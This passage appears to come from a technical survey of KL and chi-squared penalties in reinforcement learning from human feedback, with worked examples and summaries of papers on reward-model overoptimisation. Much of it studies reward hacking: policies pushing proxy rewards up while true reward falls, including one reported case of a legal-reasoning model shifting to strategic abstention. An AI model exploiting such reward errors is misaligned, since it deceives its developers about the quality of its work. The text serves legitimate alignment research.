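Some recent methods meet the condition by measuring the KL divergence from the policy that generated the current batch of training data. Zhang does this to handle training on data from a slightly outdated copy of the model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does it in experiments that train models from scratch, where no separate reference model exists. In both cases, a response with a low reference probability is one that the batch seldom contains. This applies only to the rewards observed in that batch.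 If a reward model produced them, it may have been trained on data from another source.

Even with ideal data, the KL penalty differs from a count-based penalty in two ways. It does not include the sample size n, so a developer who collects 10,000 times as much data has to lower β by hand to benefit from it, while a pessimistic penalty of c/√count shrinks by a factor of 100 without retuning. The KL penalty also rises more slowly for very rare responses. If a response is 10,000 times rarer than C, the KL penalty for always choosing it is only 3.4 times C's, while the pessimistic penalty would be 100 times C's.

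### Estimating the KL changes the objective

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models, because it involves every possible response. Training software estimates it from the responses the model writes, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Two estimates are common. If ρ is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, they are

K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

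Under the current policy ρ averages 1, so the two have the same average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less. For the policy at β = 0.1 in the table above, they take these values:

| Action | Current probability | K1 | K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.16 | −1.63 | 2.47 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.58 | 3.37 | 2.41 |
| Average | | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Training needs the gradient of this average, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters. A small change to the parameters alters both the estimate for each response and how often the model writes that response. Adding the estimate to the loss (the quantity that training minimises) captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback traditionally subtracts the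 penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Its standard form adds the penalty to the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradient for each combination. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1, always using responses from the current model.

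| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 | loss | that of a different penalty | stable |

Adding K1 to the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. Adding it to the reward worked best. At β = 0.05 with Qwen2.5-7B, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With the Llama model, the relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Both stable combinations scored higher with a lower β.

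Common GRPO implementations put K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient for each token is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's choices instead of the current model's. This penalty discourages the model from abandoning the reference's usual choices but does little to stop it from overusing rare ones. In the three-action example, with exact gradients, the best policy under this penalty at β = 0.5 takes C 10% of the time and earns 0.510, less than the baseline. At β = 0.1 it takes C 78% of the time and earns 0.276.

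The limit of exp(1/β) disappears too. If one response has an estimated reward of 1 and all others have 0, the best policy gives it a probability of at least 1 − β, however rare it was. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million response would end up at 90% instead of 2.2%. Training can reinforce the response only after sampling it, so this may take very long in practice, but the penalty would not prevent it.

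There are several ways to correct the gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The gradient then also includes the change in frequencies, and the unwanted terms in ρ cancel. The report attributes unstable training to the uncorrected version, which gives a token a weight of 500 if the reference gives it a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001. For language models that generate text by diffusion, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses half the squared log ratio, whose gradient is also correct.

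Another option is to cap extreme log ratios. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), this reduces noise but changes the objective. The change matters most for actions like C, whose log ratio of 3.37 counts as 2 under a cap of 2. Making C still more likely then does not increase the penalty each time C is used.

### Who still uses the penalty?

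Huang and colleagues say the KL penalty is widely used, but they find little consensus on core algorithmic choices in the recipes for leading open models. Recipes from 2025 and 2026 also differ on the penalty.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the KL penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *EVE* (2026), which trains models on images and text, borrows from DAPO, a recipe that dropped the penalty, but restores it for stability. *EXPO* (2026) criticizes the usual fixed coefficient and instead strengthens the penalty when the model answers most of a batch correctly and relaxes it when the model is failing. This adjustment depends on the model's success rate, not on how well anyone has tested a response.

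Other papers drop the KL penalty. *MiMo* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Xiaomi, reports that removing it improved learning without making training less stable. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) set its weight to zero after finding that training was more efficient that way. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because its two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the model being trained and the reference model.

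These three recipes all train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and logic puzzles. A checking program can score a rare response as accurately as a common one, so there is little risk of a lucky estimate like C's. The recipes' success without a penalty is therefore weak evidence about training against a learned reward model, where that risk is real. Shah and colleagues' finding that a lower β gives higher scores has the same limitation, because they also used checkable answers.

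When answers can be checked, the penalty mainly keeps training stable and preserves a variety of strategies. Shah and colleagues found that training on outdated responses was unstable without a penalty and stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even at β = 0.005. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a long task, and its error rose during training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that, without the penalty, training concentrates on whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start.

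The penalty does not always keep training stable. *ARMOR* (2026) took a model at its best point, just before further training made it worse, and continued training with a penalty for moving away from that point. None of the penalty strengths it tested made training both stable and productive. It attributes this to the direction of the KL divergence, which lets a model drop some of the reference's behaviour with little penalty. In the three-action example, never taking C again while keeping the other two actions in the same proportion would incur a penalty of only 0.02β.

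DeepSeek has since used the KL divergence differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains more than ten specialist models with GRPO, then distils them into one model by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the final model and the specialists. This distillation replaces the stage that previously trained one model on all kinds of task with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also ends with this kind of distillation, and attributes nearly all its gains to better training data and environments. The distillation has no reward term, so the specialists take the place of the reference model and the final model copies them as closely as it can, including any behaviour they learned from too little data.

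## When does staying close to the reference limit the harm from a wrong reward?

The usual argument for the KL penalty is that if a reward model is accurate on the reference model's responses, it should stay fairly accurate on the responses of a similar model. A short calculation shows that whether this holds depends on how we measure similarity.

### A bound on the reward error

Write e(y) for the estimated reward of response y minus its true reward. Suppose for now that the rated responses came from the reference model, so that the errors are small on average over its responses. After training, what matters is the average error over the responses of the new policy π:

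the sum over y of π(y) × e(y) = the sum over y of π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × e(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the reference model's responses of a product, the probability ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. Therefore

average error under π ≤ (root-mean-square error under π_ref) × √(1 + χ²).

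Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical, and 1 + χ² is the average of the squared ratio under the reference model. For a policy that always gives the same response, 1 + χ² equals the concentrability.

In the three-action example, the root-mean-square error under the baseline is 0.113, and nearly all of it comes from C. For the KL solutions in the previous section, the bound works out as follows:

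| β | KL from baseline | √(1 + χ²) | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.006 | 1.01 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 1.03 | 0.117 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 0.167 | 0.134 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 4.17 | 0.473 | 0.471 |
| 0.05 | 3.74 | 6.90 | 0.783 | 0.782 |

At β = 0.1 the KL divergence is only 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm), yet the error can be up to 4.2 times the root-mean-square error under the baseline, and it nearly reaches that limit. The limit comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is exact when the errors are proportional to the probability ratios. Training pushes the policy towards that case because it raises the probability of responses with high estimates, which tend to have positive errors.

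### How a small KL hides a large ratio

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio under the new policy, while 1 + χ² averages the ratio itself. At β = 0.1, C is 29 times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline, but the logarithm of 29 is only 3.4.

The gap widens for rarer responses. If the reference model writes a response one time in a million, and a policy writes it 5% of the time and otherwise copies the reference, the KL divergence is 0.49 nats, about a quarter of the value at β = 0.1 above. The ratio is 50,000, and √(1 + χ²) is 50.

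If the errors are bounded, a small KL does limit how much the average error can grow. By Pinsker's inequality, moving from the reference to π raises it by at most w × √(KL/2), where w is the range of the errors. In the million-to-one example, this limit is about half of w. But the limit depends on the largest errors, which more data may not reduce. A reward model can become very accurate on typical responses while remaining badly wrong about a response that no one has rated. The chi-squared bound shrinks in proportion to the typical error, so better data tighten it even if a few large errors remain.

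### Penalising the ratio itself

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, used this difference to explain overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the estimated reward while the true reward stalls or falls. They concluded that it happens mostly because the usual algorithms fail to use information in the data, rather than because the data contain too little information to prevent it. Their reason is that pessimistic methods can compete with any policy that the data cover, while a learner with only a KL penalty cannot.

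Their example has four actions and a dataset of n comparisons between pairs of actions drawn from the reference policy:

- The reference takes a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time.
- It takes each of two rare actions with probability 1/(2n). One of them is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner does not know which.
- The rest of the time it takes a fourth action, worth 0.

With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare action appears in the data. The learner then can't tell them apart and may assign the high reward to the wrong one. No method can reliably find the best action in this case, but a good method should still do about as well as the safe action, which has plenty of data.

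If the learner guesses wrong, the KL solution at β = 0.1 takes the worthless rare action 60% of the time and earns 0.20. It takes the safe action 40% of the time, less often than the reference, which takes it 50% of the time. Huang and colleagues connect this with a known oddity of preference training, in which the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fall. They prove that for every β up to 1/(2 log n), about 0.11 here, the loss relative to the safe action stays above a fixed amount however large n is. A larger β avoids that mistake but leaves too much probability on the fourth action. The KL solution earns the most, 0.42, when β is near 0.22. A careful choice of β therefore limits the damage in this example, but in a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix, the KL solution fails at every β.

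The proposed remedy, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the KL solution to derive a reward from the language model. Up to a constant for each prompt, a response's reward is β × log z, where z is its probability ratio. DPO then adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit people's choices between pairs of responses. χPO replaces log z with z + log z, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, and clips extreme values. It keeps the KL penalty because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the rearrangement no longer works.

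With rewards between 0 and R, the combined penalty limits the ratio to roughly 1 + R/β, whereas the KL penalty allows exp(R/β). If β = 0.1 and a one-in-a-million response has an estimated reward of 1 while all others have 0, its probability rises to about 9 in a million under the combined penalty, compared with 2.2% under the KL penalty. In the four-action example with the same β, the combined penalty gives the wrong rare action a probability of 3% instead of 60%, and the policy earns 0.47.

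The improvement is smaller in the three-action example. At β = 0.1, the combined penalty gives C a probability of 8%, compared with 58% under the KL penalty, and raises the true value from 0.372 to 0.535. But no β raises the true value above about 0.543, while SPIBB reached 0.670. Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty uses only the reference probabilities, so it limits the probability of the well-tested B as well as C.

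### What χPO guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that, for any comparison policy π* and a suitable β, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V × exp(2R) × √[C(π*) × log(|Π|/δ) / n].

C(π*) is the average probability ratio under π*, which equals 1 + χ². Earlier sections used the largest ratio to define concentrability. |Π| is the number of candidate policies, V limits the range of the implied rewards, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Because the reference has C = 1, the guarantee also limits how much worse the new policy can be than the reference.

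The proof splits the loss into two parts, as Jin and colleagues' proof for pessimism did. One part comes from underestimating π*, and it depends only on how well the data cover π*. The other comes from overestimating the new policy. Let s be the root-mean-square error under the reference, and let x = 1 + χ² for the new policy. The bound derived above limits the overestimate to about s × √x, and the penalty subtracts β × x. The difference s√x − βx is at most s²/(4β), so however far the new policy moves from the reference, its gain from errors can exceed the penalty by only that small amount. The KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, because √x can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

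The guarantee requires that the comparisons come from the reference policy and that the candidate policies include the best one under the combined penalty. It also requires that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward. The factor exp(2R) comes from this model and is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on C(π*), which the user doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing C(π*) gives a bound proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root.

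This kind of guarantee is impossible if people's preferences do not come from a single reward, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Huang and colleagues construct two patterns of preference that no algorithm can tell apart well enough, even though the reference covers a best policy to within a factor of 2. Any algorithm has an expected loss of at least 1/8 on at least one of them, no matter how much data it has.

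They tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline. The percentages are averages over three training runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
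| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and there the two methods perform about equally. A weak penalty or long training harms χPO much less than DPO, partly because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's at the same β. If each method uses its best setting from the table, the difference disappears. χPO's lower sensitivity still matters in practice when nobody can measure the true reward and tune β against it, but one small model on one task is weak evidence.

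### When the reward measures the wrong thing

The bound holds for any error, including those unrelated to sparse data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply the same idea to rewards that leave out part of what the designer wanted. They call such a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

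Let r be this correlation. Their main theorem states that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and the σs are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. The three-action example shows how tight this can be. The estimated and true rewards have a correlation of 0.27 under the baseline. For the KL solution at β = 0.5, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.0018, and the actual gain is 0.0021. At β = 0.2 it allows a loss of up to 0.022, and the actual loss is 0.017.

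The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²). The bracket in the theorem is zero for the base policy, so it is at least zero for the policy that maximises this objective, and that policy's true reward can't be below the base policy's. In the example, the objective gives B 78% and C 22%, for a true value of 0.573, which is a larger improvement than any KL penalty achieved.

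But calculating r requires the true reward. A cautious user could set λ = σ_proxy, which is safe for any positive correlation. However, by Cauchy–Schwarz, the proxy gain never exceeds σ_proxy × √χ², so the objective is never positive and no policy scores higher on it than the base policy. Choosing a useful λ therefore requires some outside knowledge of how good the proxy is.

When a policy acts over several steps, it also matters what the divergence compares. A KL penalty in language model training compares action probabilities, while Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies visit each state and action. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has action probabilities close to the base policy's, but over many steps the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty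 on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum improvement. The two comparisons are the same for a language model that writes a single response.

Nobody can calculate visit frequencies exactly in a large problem, so they train a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's. Its output estimates the log ratio, which then goes into the penalty. They tried this in five settings:

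- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, the automated cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
- In glucose control, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In language model training, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
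- In a gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
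| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that happened without one. Most of the further gain came from comparing visits instead of actions, especially in glucose control. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a clear difference only in the gridworld. In language model training, the switch added 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited, ignoring actions, did best, at −10.24.

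These figures also use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. Chi-squared penalties and penalties on visits tended to work over a wider range of strengths. As with χPO, that may be the more useful property, since a real user would have to choose a strength without knowing the true reward.

### Errors with heavy tails

Pinsker's limit fails if the errors have no upper bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error. They consider the case where the distribution of estimated rewards under the reference model is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They show that in this case, for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average estimated reward above M and a KL divergence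 from the reference below ε.

The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses whose error exceeds t to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. These responses are rare, but each adds more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10:

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | Rise in average error | KL | χ² |
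| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

The KL divergence can be as small as we like while the estimated reward stays 15 higher. If the true reward itself has light tails, its average hardly moves, because the policy almost always behaves like the reference. The chi-squared divergence goes up instead of down, so a chi-squared penalty would rule these policies out. (The chi-squared bound has its own requirement, a finite root-mean-square error, which fails for still heavier tails.)

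With an exponential tail, the KL divergence of the same construction stays at about 10 nats however high the threshold is. The general reason is that a heavy-tailed reward makes the normalising sum Z in the KL solution infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

When the tails are light enough, the result can be much better. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The KL solution raises the average true reward by 1/β and the average error by 4/β. Most of the apparent gain is error, but the true reward keeps improving as β falls. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for light-tailed errors independent of the true reward.

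Independence is a strong assumption, and the paper gives an example of what happens without it. The true reward is again normal with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 if the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so the estimate is unbiased at every level of true reward. If we select responses with ever higher estimates, we mostly get mediocre responses with large errors. The paper gives 0 as the limit of their true reward, but a direct calculation gives 1. Either way, the true reward stops improving, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

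Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards are heavy-tailed in two open reward models, based on models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards were also roughly normal, but the results for the larger model were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with very high rewards. The best string they found was so unlikely under Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and the average reward would rise by only 0.026.

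The search found no sign of the catastrophic case in these two models, but it covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and both models are small by current standards. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that earlier experiments still found overoptimisation with reward models, and they suspect that errors and true quality are not independent in practice.

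The theorem also shows only that the harmful policies exist. Training may not find them, because it has to sample an extremely rare response before it can reinforce it, and other policies may score just as well. Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error if the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which would receive no extra penalty for very large losses if its reward were clipped.

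### How many samples a KL-regularised problem needs

There are also favourable theoretical results for the KL penalty. Researchers have worked out how much data a learner needs when its goal is to maximise true reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy for this goal is the KL solution computed with the true rewards, which we call the regularised optimum.

Early analyses found that getting within ε of the regularised optimum takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, reduced this to 1/ε for small ε and proved that no method can do better in general. For ε = 0.01, this lowers the number of samples from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constant factors.

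The faster rate comes from the curvature of the objective. As the previous section showed, a policy's regularised value falls short of the best by β times its KL divergence from the regularised optimum. Near the optimum, the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference between policies, so small reward errors cause a loss roughly proportional to (error)²/β. With n samples, the errors shrink as 1/√n, so the loss shrinks roughly as 1/n.

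Zhao and colleagues' method collects data in two stages. It first samples responses from the reference model and trains an intermediate policy on their ratings, then samples more responses from that policy. The first stage needs enough data to cover the alternatives. This amount is proportional to 1/β² and does not grow as ε shrinks. An offline learner can't collect the second batch, but *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a pessimistic offline learner achieves the 1/ε rate if the data cover the regularised optimum, and that some such coverage is necessary.

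Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, then found the rate for every strength of the penalty, up to logarithmic factors. In the form that Liu gives it, the number of samples is

S × A × C / (ε × max(ε, β)),

where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses and C is the concentrability of the regularised optimum. With β above ε, the count grows as 1/ε. With β below ε, the penalty no longer helps and the count grows as 1/ε². For a language model S × A is astronomically large, so this formula describes small problems, and results for reward models replace S × A with a measure of how many different reward functions the model could represent. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the 1/ε rate for the KL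 divergence in the opposite direction as well.

Data from the reference policy always cover the regularised optimum to some degree. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL penalty caps every probability ratio at exp(1/β), so C is at most exp(1/β) for these data. Ji and colleagues list a 2025 result showing that learners that use the KL solution without pessimism also achieve the 1/ε rate, but the amount of data they need has an extra factor of exp(1/β). A strong KL penalty is therefore enough by itself, but a weak one may not be.

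As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the coverage condition of Song and colleagues (2024) limits the probability ratios only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, which is 2/β when rewards are at most 1. In the three-action example, this restriction makes no difference to the largest ratio for any β below about 0.51. Always taking C has a KL divergence of 3.91, so the condition still includes that policy and the largest ratio is still 50. Song and colleagues' guarantee grows as the square of this ratio divided by ε², while Zhao and colleagues' version grows in proportion to the ratio and to 1/(βε). Song and colleagues also conjectured that the plug-in learner can fail when the data cover only the best policy. Liu's counterexample, mentioned earlier, confirms a failure of this kind for observed rewards, though not for preferences.

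### Close to the regularised optimum, far from the best reward

All these fast rates measure the loss on the regularised objective. The learner gets credit for coming close to a policy that still pays the KL penalty, and that policy may earn much less than the best one. In the three-action example, the best policy earns 0.68:

| β | True value of the regularised optimum | True value of the trained policy | Loss on the regularised objective | Shortfall from 0.68 |
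| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.529 | 0.019 | 0.151 |
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.092 | 0.170 |
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.308 |

At β = 1 the trained policy is within 0.008 of its target, but that target is 0.533, barely better than the baseline's 0.526. More data would only bring the policy closer to the target.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, make the same distinction for preference data whose labels are randomly changed to protect people's privacy. Earlier work measured the unregularised reward and found a loss that shrinks as 1/√n. Wu and colleagues measure the regularised objective and get 1/n. They defend this choice because it evaluates the policy on the function that training optimises. That is reasonable for studying an algorithm, but a user usually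 cares about the reward.

A guarantee on the regularised objective does imply one on the true reward. For any comparison policy,

shortfall in true reward ≤ regularised loss + β × KL(comparison policy, reference).

The policy that always takes B has a KL divergence of 1.71 from the reference. To keep the second term below 0.05, β has to be below 0.03, and in general β has to shrink in proportion to the accuracy we want. But once β is as small as ε, the number of samples needed under Ji and colleagues' formula is again on the order of 1/ε². The faster rate therefore doesn't let us approach the highest true reward with fewer samples. It applies when the user wants to stay near the reference for some other reason, such as keeping a language model's responses varied.

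## Do penalties that depend on the data work better than a KL penalty alone?

Unlike the KL penalty, a penalty for uncertainty accounts for how well tested a response is, provided that someone can measure the uncertainty. How much it can improve results depends on how well the KL penalty works alone.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Nobody can afford enough human ratings to track the true reward throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

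They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but the KL divergence of its output from the model's ordinary output is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score's gain:

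- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes the damage that builds up later. The whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak under the best-of-n formula, or about 7.4 times under the other formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

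Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model had little effect on the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked, although a model with 6 billion parameters started from a better gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less.

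Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, at several strengths, the policy had higher proxy scores at a given distance from its starting point, but no measurably higher gold scores. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Stopping early is still worth a lot, but a developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know where the peak is.

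Independent, light-tailed errors would not make the gold score fall, as the previous section explained, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If they are right, a penalty aimed at such responses should work better than one that discourages all movement equally.

### Newer reward models

Later work finds the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in models trained for legal reasoning. The failure there is partly a loss of ability and partly a switch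 to a different kind of output, which the paper describes as strategic abstention.

Retraining the reward model on fresh responses delays the decline. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from eight rounds to sixteen helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains.

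How far a policy can safely move should depend on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. They also prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that

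gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min[KL budget, log(1 + 2pM)]),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The measured peaks grew in proportion to √log M, as the bound suggests. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth with √M. Growth with log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, only about doubles the budget, from 6.4 nats to 12.6.

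A developer can use this to adjust the KL penalty to the size of the dataset, but it gives one budget for all responses. In the three-action example, where the learner has 18 records of B and 2 of C, a developer can't use one budget to loosen the limit on B while keeping it tight on C.

### Subtract the uncertainty, then tilt

Combining pessimism with a KL penalty takes two steps. The learner subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward, as in a lower confidence bound, and then puts the result into the KL solution:

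new probability ∝ reference probability × exp[(estimated reward − uncertainty penalty) / β].

In the three-action example, a penalty of 1/√count lowers the estimates for A, B and C from 0.50, 0.70 and 1.00 to 0.39, 0.46 and 0.29. At β = 0.1, the policy then takes A 67% of the time, B 32% and C 1%. It earns 0.556, against 0.372 for the KL penalty alone and 0.526 for the baseline. Other temperatures give these true values:

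| β | KL penalty alone | With 1/√count subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.532 |
| 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| 0.1 | 0.372 | 0.556 |
| 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.591 |
| 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.664 |

A low temperature concentrates the policy on C when the KL penalty is used alone, but on B once the uncertainty penalty puts B ahead of C. The policy's value then approaches 0.68, the value under pure pessimism.

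One reason to keep the KL penalty is that the uncertainty penalty may be too weak. If the uncertainty penalty is halved to 0.5/√count, C still ranks ahead of B, and a purely pessimistic learner always takes C and earns 0.20. The combined policy earns 0.550 at β = 0.1, because C's lead is now small and its reference probability is low. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty's protection is mostly gone, and the policy earns 0.328.

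Unlike the KL penalty alone, the combination also responds to the amount of evidence. At β = 0.1, a record of 2,000 successes out of 2,000 would raise C's share from 1% to 86%.

### Pessimistic soft value iteration

Liu extends this combination to problems with many steps and random transitions. The method, pessimistic soft value iteration, works as follows:

1. For each state and action, record the count n, the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
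2. Start with any estimate Q of the value of each action in each state.
3. Compute the "soft" value of each state, β × log of the sum over actions of [reference probability × exp(Q/β)]. This is the best achievable value after paying the KL penalty.
4. Replace each Q with the average reward, plus γ times the average soft value of the next state, minus a penalty. Keep the result between 0 and H = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total. An action with no records gets 0.
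5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until Q stops changing, then tilt the reference policy by exp(Q/β).

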